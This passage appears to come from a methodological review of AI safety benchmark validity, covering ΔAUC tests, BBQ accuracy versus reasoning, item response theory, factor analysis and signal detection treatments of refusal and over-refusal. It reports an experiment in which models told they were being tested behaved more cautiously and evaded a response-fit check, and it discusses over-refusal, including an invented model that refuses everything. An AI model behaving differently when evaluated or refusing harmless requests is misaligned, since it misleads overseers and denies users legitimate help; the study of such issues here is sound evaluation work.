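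For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers cut the larger one down to the size of the smaller and hid 20% of the results. They fitted two versions of the formula, one with a single $\theta$ per model for both benchmarks and one with a separate $\theta$ per model for each benchmark. They used both versions to predict the hidden results, and repeated the procedure with ten random splits.

Their measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The quantity of interest is the improvement from using two traits:

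$$\Delta\text{AUC}=\text{AUC}_\text{separate}-\text{AUC}_\text{shared}$$

A value near zero means that one trait predicts the results about as well as two.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Capability, same label | 0.012 |
| Safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
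| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability | 0.016 |

The results mostly agree with the rank correlations. Separate traits help more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, and a single trait works about as well for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark as for two reasoning benchmarks. But the differences are modest. A ΔAUC of 0.032 means that separate traits correctly order about three more pass–fail pairs out of 100. A single trait works better for refusal benchmarks than for safety benchmarks on average, and only slightly worse than for reasoning benchmarks, so the refusal benchmarks probably have more in common than their rank correlations suggest.

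The 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret. In the shared version, a higher $\theta$ raises a model's chance of passing every item, so this version cannot represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before pairing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing this for refusal and over-refusal. Without that reversal, a single tendency to refuse could raise one score and lower the other, producing a large ΔAUC.

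The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The interval for safety benchmarks, 0.0319 to 0.0326, comes from resampling items, so it does not measure how much the result would change with other models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed.

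Another difficulty is that the formula assumes each benchmark measures only one trait. Stewart and colleagues found that one trait was too few for HarmBench, which is among the 37. Desai and colleagues accept that the formula does not suit every benchmark, and they treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

The two analyses sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, which suggests that they measure something similar. But their ΔAUC is 0.063, about twice the average for safety benchmarks with the same label. Models rank in a similar order on both benchmarks, although a model's results on one poorly predict which items it will pass on the other.

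### Scoring format against concept

Two further analyses come closer to the original multitrait-multimethod design. In the first, Desai and colleagues used benchmarks that report gender bias and racial bias separately. The correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. If these scores measure what their names suggest, BBQ's gender score should instead correlate more with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's own race score. Gender bias and racial bias may well be related, but this would not explain why two measures of gender bias correlate so weakly.

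For the second analysis, the researchers chose reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the three labels whose benchmarks use more than one format. The formats are multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by a language-model judge. When they clustered the benchmarks by the similarity of their rankings, SG-Bench's multiple-choice refusal test was grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, away from the refusal benchmarks that use a judge.

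They measured the effect of format with a partial Mantel test. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, but correlations between benchmarks are not independent, because each benchmark contributes to many of them. A simple Mantel test, as Guillot and Rousset (2011) explain in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measures how closely two tables of pairwise distances match, then shuffles the order of the items in one table thousands of times. The p-value depends on how often a shuffled table matches as well as the real one. The partial version also allows for a third table. Here the regression is

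$$\rho_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_\text{concept}\,C_{ij}+\beta_\text{format}\,F_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, $C_{ij}$ records whether they have the same concept label, and $F_{ij}$ records whether they have the same format.

| How the researchers coded format | Coefficient for format | Coefficient for concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
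| Language-model judge or not | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

With three formats, the coefficients for shared concept and shared format are both positive, but the one for format is twice as large. When formats are distinguished only by whether a language model judges the responses, sharing a concept no longer predicts higher agreement. These results apply only to the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks among the 48.

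The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20 benchmarks with one of the three labels form 190 pairs. In 155 of these, the two benchmarks share both concept and format or share neither, so the pair cannot show whether concept or format matters. Of the other 35 pairs, 16 match a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Capability benchmarks tend to agree whatever their label, but this coding counts their agreement as an effect of format because neither benchmark uses a judge. The remaining 19 pairs all involve SG-Bench's multiple-choice test.

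The result could therefore change a lot with a few more multiple-choice refusal benchmarks, or with reasoning benchmarks scored by a judge. The three-format version is a fairer comparison because the reasoning benchmarks are split between multiple choice and exact match.

The reported p-values are also probably too small, although the coefficients are unaffected. Shuffling is valid only if the items are interchangeable, and some of the benchmarks are closely related. XSafety appears once in English and once in other languages, and SGXSTest covers the same kind of exaggerated caution as XSTest, but in a Singaporean context. Guillot and Rousset simulated a similar case, with unrelated variables measured at sites where neighbours resemble one another. With the strongest resemblance, tests that should have given 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%, and the partial version of the test did not solve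 the problem.

### BBQ as a measure of bias or of reasoning

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) has 58,492 questions about people from different social groups. As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains, each question has an answer that fits a stereotype, an answer that goes against it and an "unknown" option. "Unknown" is correct in the ambiguous version, where the text does not settle the question, while the disambiguated version includes the answer in the text.

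In one ambiguous question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that simply reasons badly. BBQ therefore has two metrics, accuracy and a bias score. For ambiguous questions the bias score is

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\,(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown". Three invented models, each with 100 ambiguous questions, show how far the metrics can diverge:

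| Model | Unknown | Stereotyped | Against stereotype | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| C | 34 | 33 | 33 | 34% | 0 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but only B favours stereotypes. Model C has by far the lowest accuracy because it guesses. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to the Philippines, notes that low accuracy on disambiguated questions need not indicate bias. It treats low accuracy on ambiguous questions as a sign of stereotyping, but guessing can also lower accuracy on those questions, as it does for model C.

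Desai and colleagues used a relabelling test to find out whether BBQ accuracy belongs with the bias benchmarks or the reasoning benchmarks. The statistic is

$$S=\text{mean }|\rho|\text{ with the proposed label}-\text{mean }|\rho|\text{ with the current label}$$

A positive value favours the proposed label. They resampled model families 5,000 times to get a confidence interval.

| Benchmark | Current label | Proposed label | S | 95% interval |
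|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge or comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 | All below zero |

The hypothesis about BBQ came from *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and extracted three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. BBQ had a loading of 1.01 on the reasoning factor, higher than the mathematics benchmark GSM8K at 0.96. This was only tentative evidence because the sample was small and the factor model fitted poorly.

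*BenchMIRT* (2026), a separate study from the non-profit research institute Ai2, also links BBQ scores to reasoning. It estimated two latent traits from the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks. BBQ scores correlated 0.85 with the general reasoning trait and −0.06 with the safety trait. Although all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, three studies with different models and statistics make a strong case that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning.

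The relabelling test used only BBQ's accuracy, so these results do not show that its bias score is invalid. Desai and colleagues also averaged accuracy over both versions of the questions, and a model needs comprehension to answer the disambiguated ones correctly. In addition, bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that one of them can easily be closer to reasoning benchmarks than to the rest of its group. The test therefore shows that BBQ accuracy behaves like a reasoning score, but not that the other bias benchmarks measure bias any better.

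The choice of metric affects what developers tell the public. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer model could score higher on BBQ because it reasons better, with no change in bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes BBQ, along with a test of political even-handedness. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists a different bias evaluation, called first-person fairness.

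DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model a person's race, gender, age, education and other attributes, and the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much these predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequalities may predict larger differences and so look less fair.

This would explain why the benchmark's correlations with knowledge are negative. The relabelling statistic does not account for the sign of a correlation, so it would be misleading to call DecodingTrust-Fair a "knowledge benchmark" when models with more knowledge tend to score worse on it. The researchers also proposed the knowledge label after seeing the same correlations they used to test it, so the reported p-value of 0.002 is too low.

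OR-Bench's over-refusal score, by contrast, is much closer to the other over-refusal benchmarks than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, which shows that the test does not group every benchmark with capability. But the other two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and SGXSTest, also use free responses and the same default judge, a Qwen model, which might explain the similarity. When Desai and colleagues rescored all three with a Llama model, the statistic closest to zero moved from −0.52 to −0.58, so the quirks of one judge are not the explanation. Biases common to both judges might still contribute, and testing this would require experiments on the judges themselves.

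### Objections and the authors' replies

Some of the labels are very broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers dangerous knowledge, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and answers to questions about risks from advanced AI. "Bias" includes both a benchmark that rewards models for treating groups differently where this is appropriate and DecodingTrust-Fair, which penalises differences between groups. There is little reason to expect a high correlation between these two, even if both are excellent. Desai and colleagues say their labels are broad because developers describe their concepts vaguely, and they ask developers to state what a concept includes and excludes. That is reasonable, but a low average correlation under "bias" may still be due more to the breadth of the label than to a flaw in any one benchmark.

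The study also does not control for general ability, which affects scores on many benchmarks. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common, making different concepts look like one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the first principal component, the dimension that accounts for the most variation across benchmarks, before comparing the variation that remains. Reasoning and knowledge might then turn out to be distinct after all. BBQ accuracy might turn out to measure general ability more than reasoning in particular, but that would not make it a better measure of bias.

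Older, weaker models do not seem to explain the results. Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their comparisons separately for models released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight held in both groups, and some were stronger among the newer models. The gap in convergence between capability and safety rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and the difference between the format and concept coefficients, with format coded as judge or no judge, rose from 0.43 to 0.84. The ninth comparison, on OR-Bench, still favoured the over-refusal label in both groups, but with half as many models the confidence interval included zero.

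The most important objection is that a weak correlation between safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean they are badly made. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. Safety concepts may also have parts that need not correlate, particularly since what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. Desai and colleagues make this point themselves and do not treat low correlations as evidence of poor construction. Their method cannot distinguish a good measure of one part of refusal from a bad measure of the whole.

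Either way, the benchmarks are not interchangeable. A developer who uses one refusal benchmark to validate another would first need to explain why the two should agree.

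## How many traits lie behind safety scores

The most obvious reason two refusal benchmarks would agree is that a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, produces both scores. If so, one number per model should account for most of the differences between models in which prompts they refuse. Item response theory and factor analysis can test this, but both need each model's result on each item, not only its total.

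### Difficulty and discrimination

The formula that Desai and colleagues used assumes that every item is equally good at telling models apart. The two-parameter model gives each item its own discrimination, $a_i$:

$$P(Y_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

As before, $\theta_m$ is model $m$'s position on the latent trait and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. A model passes a safety item by responding safely. Discrimination determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with the trait, as three invented items show:

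| Request | Discrimination | Difficulty | Pass if θ = −1 | Pass if θ = 0 | Pass if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly insulting joke | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Scam message | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Scam message in a long story | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

Two models with the same total can therefore get different trait estimates. Suppose a test has two items like the joke and one like the plain scam message. Model A passes both joke items and fails the scam item, while model B passes one joke item and the scam item. Both pass two of the three items, but the trait values that make their responses most likely are −0.47 for A and 1.25 for B.

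The software estimates each item's discrimination from the responses, so an item gets a high value if it correlates strongly with whatever the items have in common. Because that could be refusal or a judge's habit of marking polite responses as safe, a high discrimination is not evidence of validity.

The estimates can also be unstable when there are few models and many items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models in half and used each half separately to estimate the discrimination of items in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. The 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that kept the estimates away from extreme values.

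In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, mainly to make testing more efficient. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their trait estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be almost five units apart, although those scores differ by only about 40 responses in 1,000. The trait estimates rank the models almost exactly as the raw scores do.

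Spagliardi and colleagues also found that the formula closely reproduced the items' pass rates, and concluded that its assumptions seemed reasonable. The close match is weak evidence for a single trait, because the software can adjust each item's difficulty to fit its pass rate however many traits are involved. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be one trait, and warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models tested.

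A fitted formula also predicts which items a model should pass, so an evaluator can check for responses that don't fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the models followed this instruction on only some HarmBench items, the check detected this in at least 90% of runs, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When they followed it on every item, the check detected only 35%. Their trait estimates typically rose by 1.69, but their responses looked like those of a naturally stricter model. A trait estimate can therefore misrepresent how a model usually behaves even when the model's responses fit the formula.

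### Counting the traits

The multidimensional version of the formula gives each model several traits and each item a discrimination for each of them. With two traits it is

$$P(Y_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{i1}\theta_{m1}+a_{i2}\theta_{m2}+d_i)}}$$

where a higher $d_i$ makes the item easier. Suppose the first trait is refusing dangerous requests and the second is withholding copyrighted text. Model A has the values 1 and −1, and model B has −1 and 1. If each item depends on only one trait, with a discrimination of 2 and $d_i = 0$, A passes 88% of the dangerous items and 12% of the copyright items, and B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, the models have the same total. A formula with one trait would place both near zero and predict a 50% chance of passing every item, which is wrong for both models on both kinds of item.

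In an exploratory analysis, researchers use software to estimate which items depend on which traits, then name the traits afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that this analysis produces the dimensions rather than testing them as a hypothesis that the data could refute. In a confirmatory analysis, such as the earlier factor models of trait and method, researchers specify in advance which items depend on which traits.

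Factor analysis can do the same job with benchmark scores instead of single items. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$ should be

$$r_{ij}=\sum_k \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk}$$

where $\lambda_{ik}$ is the loading, or weight, of benchmark $i$ on factor $k$. For example, if three benchmarks load 0.94, 0.94 and −0.77 on a single factor, the first two should correlate 0.88 with each other and −0.72 with the third. The factor explains the average of the squared loadings, here 79% of the variance.

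Each extra factor improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Common ones are:

- Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors explain the correlations than a model with no correlations at all. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.
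- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, and values below 0.06 count as close.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards fit but charges for every additional parameter, so lower is better.
- Held-out prediction tests whether the extra factor helps to predict responses that the software has not seen.

These rules often disagree, especially for a small panel.

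### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each model one trait estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with a valid score on every item they kept. As a check, they fitted the multidimensional formula directly to the items.

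| Number of traits | Variance explained in the eight estimates | Gain in held-out log-likelihood from the last trait added | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | – | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 14,718 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77% | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | – | 2,286 | 582,976 |

The middle column shows how much better the formula predicted the responses of models left out of the fitting. (The last two columns come from the item-level check.)

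One trait is clearly too few, since a single factor leaves more than half of the variance unexplained and has an RMSEA of 0.32. The evidence for a third is mixed. CFI rises from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, and one form of parallel analysis supports three. But another form and BIC both support two, and RMSEA never reaches the level for close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use the third factor to describe additional structure.

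The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 and load on refusal strictness in the same direction. Both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), but contextual harm correlates with it at 0.65.

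The traits' names are less well supported than the numbers. In a forum post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say they "eyeballed" the names and that the names need more validation. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA under truthfulness.

The choice of judges raises another difficulty. Each benchmark kept the judge that its developers prescribed, and the judges line up with the factors:

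| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String match |

The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only two scored by string match, and neither was scored any other way. Their correlation of 0.58 might come from a shared trait, or from models that apologise in stock phrases and so do well on both. The second possibility is an inference from the list of judges, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report it as a finding. It would explain why AdvBench, which they list as a test of harm refusal, isn't grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The data cannot separate the effect of a shared trait from that of the scoring method. If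 both sets of responses were rescored with a language model and the two benchmarks still stood apart from the refusal group, the case for a separate trait would be much stronger.

### HarmBench as one scale or several

Stewart and colleagues looked for several traits inside one benchmark. Four of HELM Safety's datasets seemed to measure refusal of harmful requests, but three had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, which left little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67. Its 398 usable items are 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

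Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the 81 models' responses, fitted various formulas to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the formula gave to the actual response.

| Formula | Traits | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discrimination | 1 | 0.330 |
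| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Two-parameter plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 3 | 0.284 |
| Equal discrimination, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

The best formula with one trait has a log-loss of 0.322, against 0.258 for the version with a trait for each type of request. This means the typical probability given to the correct outcome rises from 72% to 77%, a moderate gain that appeared in all five splits. The exploratory version is more flexible than the confirmatory one but does worse, probably because it has to estimate 2,631 quantities instead of 1,039.

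The 0.470 is suspicious because the two-parameter model fitted even the data used to estimate it much worse than the equal-discrimination model did. The two-parameter model includes equal discrimination as a special case, so it should have fitted those data at least as well. This suggests that the software failed to find a good solution. Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore exaggerate the case for several traits. The comparison under equal discrimination, 0.330 against 0.263, avoids the problem and gives nearly the same answer as the comparison that Stewart and colleagues chose.

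Copyright requests may well explain the extra traits, since reproducing a song depends on having memorised it. The trait for copyright requests correlated only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which correlated 0.79 with each other. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separate traits for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single trait in every split, but they lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Stewart and colleagues do not take this as proof of two distinct constructs. A developer could reasonably treat the remaining items, but not the full benchmark, as close to a single scale.

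Ai2's BenchMIRT supports part of this. It fitted the multidimensional formula to more than 34,000 questions without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found that HarmBench's direct and contextual requests both aligned with the safety trait, whereas its copyright requests aligned more with general reasoning. BenchMIRT's two traits also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Six of its 16 benchmarks test reasoning, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none designed to test it, so the two studies' traits may not match even where their benchmarks overlap.

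### Items that favour one developer's models

If HarmBench measures only refusal, two models with the same tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any item, regardless of who built them. An item for which this isn't true shows differential item functioning. Because the comparison is between models with the same tendency to refuse, one developer's models being safer overall does not count as differential item functioning.

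Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and, for each item, calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

In band $s$, $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of one developer's models that pass and fail the item, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same numbers for the other developer, and $N_s$ is the total. Here are invented results for one item:

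| Band | Developer 1: pass, fail | Developer 2: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Middle | 6, 2 | 1, 3 |
| High | 6, 1 | 2, 1 |

The ratio is 2.70/0.77, so developer 1's models have about 3.5 times the odds of passing that similar models from developer 2 have. With so few models, a ratio this large could easily arise by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences and flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the largest ratio in 95% of the simulations.

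Matching models on a single HarmBench trait left 13 items over this limit, while matching them on separate traits for direct, contextual and copyright requests left only 1. Combining different traits in one score can push items over the limit even if no item is unfair. Suppose one developer's models are better at withholding copyrighted text and the other's are better at refusing dangerous requests. Models with equal totals will then differ on both kinds of item.

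However, the fall from 13 to 1 overstates the improvement. Under a looser limit, set for each item separately, Stewart and colleagues flagged 94 items with the single trait and 50 with separate traits, while chance alone should produce about 20. So separate traits removed much of the difference between developers, but probably not all of it. The researchers also note that the separate trait estimates come from the same items being tested and can absorb real developer differences.

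The paper lists several other limits. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from one developer share training methods, so they are not independent. The judges' biases affect the results, and turning a five-point grade into pass or fail discards information. The study also covers only one release of one benchmark. It shows that one trait is too few for these models, but three and seven traits predict about equally well, so it does not establish the true number.

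### Refusal and over-refusal as one trait or two

In the factor analysis, OR-Bench-Hard loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but with the opposite sign. This could mean that models differ in a single trait, from permissive to strict, with stricter models refusing more of everything. It could also reflect two traits, a general readiness to refuse and an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

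The correlations support the two-ended trait, but not conclusively. Each of the two harmful-request benchmarks explains only 45% to 59% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard. With three benchmarks, one factor can often reproduce all three correlations exactly, however many traits there really are.

Desai and colleagues found a ΔAUC of 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, which seemed to favour two traits, but they may not have reversed either score first. The formulas in their appendix give the shared trait the same positive sign on both benchmarks, with no mention of a reversal for this pair.

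Because the over-refusal scores aren't reversed, the test is biased against the two-ended trait. If a strict model responded correctly to 88% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, and a permissive model had those figures swapped, the two would differ only in strictness. The shared version would still give both models the same estimate and predict 50% for all four figures, while separate traits would predict all four correctly. The 0.062 is therefore what one would expect if a single two-ended trait produced both scores, and it can't show which reading is right. A fairer test would reverse the over-refusal scores or allow negative discriminations. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed negative values and fitted a single trait to all their items, the average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

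Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a better way to frame the question. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusal. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F) \qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

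where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| B | 98% | 30% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
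| C | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |

Model B is stricter than model A but no better at recognising harm. Model C is no stricter than A and is worse at recognising harm. If real models differed only in strictness, as A and B do, a single trait running from lenient to strict would be enough to explain their safety scores.

The correlation between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones depends on the mix of these differences. On the $z$ scale, the two scores are $d'/2-c$ and $d'/2+c$. If $d'$ and $c$ are unrelated across models, the share of the variance that comes from $d'$ is

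$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' correlations average about −0.72, which would put the share at 14%. Desai and colleagues' average of −0.42 would put it at 29%. These are rough figures, because the benchmarks used different prompts for the two scores, and random error pushes the estimate towards 50%. They do suggest that strictness accounts for most of the differences between models, and the ability to tell requests apart for a smaller part.

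That ability may matter more in newer models. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, which corresponds to the share rising from about 24% to 35%. With only 26 or 27 models in each group, the change could be due to chance.

Judges can also affect the correlation. A judge that counts partial answers as refusals raises a cautious model's refusal score and lowers its score for accepting harmless requests, which makes the correlation look more negative. When Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge with another language model, the average correlation moved only from −0.42 to −0.48, so one judge's way of scoring probably doesn't explain most of it.

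Studies outside plain refusal tests also support two traits. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined whether AI agents know when not to act, and found that $d'$ and $c$ changed separately. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, $d'$ barely moved (1.27 to 1.32), but $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was readier to act. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 2.06. These results are only a parallel, because deciding whether to act is different from deciding whether to refuse a harmful request.

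BenchMIRT gives more direct evidence. Ai2 found that the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a benchmark that mixes them with jailbreak attempts, were related mainly to general reasoning rather than to the opposite end of the safety trait. XSTest, which is split between over-refusal and safety items, was related to both reasoning and safety. These results would be expected if answering harmless requests correctly takes some understanding as well as permissiveness. Two traits describe the scores better than one, although one of them accounts for most of the variation in scores on current benchmarks. The strongest test would be to send every model matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and use the same judge for both.

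### Scores that are meant to be composites

A developer might reply that a safety score was never meant to measure a single trait. Like the Apgar score, it could combine refusal, truthfulness and privacy because users need all three, whether or not they correlate. Statisticians call such a measure formative, because its components define it. Components should correlate only in a reflective measure, where a trait causes the responses.

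Treating HELM Safety's average as a deliberate composite is a good answer to much of the evidence above. The finding that HarmBench measures several traits would then not make the average invalid. But the developer would have to defend the choice of components and their weights, and couldn't do so by citing high correlations between the components.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are more critical of composites whose parts conflict. They tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items could reproduce the ranking of models on an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that a higher score meant a stricter model on all three benchmarks.

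The reversed average is easier to measure, but it would be a poor guide to which model to use:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Usually judges correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 63% |

Only the plain average ranks these two invented models correctly for someone who wants a model that is both safe and useful. The reversed average measures strictness, a coherent trait that few buyers would want to maximise. Even the plain average gives refusal twice the weight of answering harmless requests, because two of the three benchmarks measure refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the traits separately and justify the weights in any total.

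A dataset's stated weight may also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. If nearly every model passes nearly every item in a dataset, that dataset adds about the same amount to every total and hardly affects the ranking. This is true of three of the four refusal datasets in HELM Safety, so differences in refusal come mostly from HarmBench, including its copyright items.

Each component of a composite score still needs to be validated. If an index includes a refusal score that actually counts apologies, models that apologise more will score better on the index, however well its developer has justified the weights.

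## Response length, tone and the judge as shared artifacts

Apologies and response length are artifacts, features that change a score without belonging to the construct. Models usually refuse in a few apologetic sentences and comply at length, so word count can predict refusal scores, attack success rates and harmfulness scores.

Suppose refusals average 30 words and answers to harmful requests average 400. A model that refuses 80% of requests then averages 104 words per response, and a model that refuses 40% averages 252. An evaluator could rank these models correctly by word count alone, without a judge. The word count would also agree well with any sensible judge, and a developer might report that agreement as evidence of validity. The word count would be wrong only for responses that break the pattern, such as a short but dangerous answer or a long explanation of why the model won't help.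 As flat refusals become rarer, a score that depends on length could change even if safety does not.

Length and tone can affect several judges in the same way, as courtesy did for metric C. Halo, which Thorndike suspected in the ratings of teachers, arises within a single judge when its overall impression of a response affects its rating of every trait. If a polite tone leads a judge to rate a response as more cautious, less compliant and less harmful, the judge's scores for those traits will correlate more strongly than the traits themselves do. In the multitrait-multimethod matrix, halo raises only the correlations between scores from the same judge.

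An evaluator can check for these problems by adjusting scores for length, editing the length or tone of responses without changing their content, or using a different judge.

### Adjusting for length

The usual adjustment is a partial correlation, which removes whatever length predicts from both scores and correlates the rest. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two scores, and $r_{xL}$ and $r_{yL}$ are their correlations with length, then

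$$r_{xy\cdot L}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xL}\,r_{yL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xL}^2)(1-r_{yL}^2)}}$$

Suppose refusal and harmlessness correlate 0.60 across models, and both correlate −0.70 with average response length. The partial correlation is $(0.60-0.49)/(1-0.49)$, or about 0.22.

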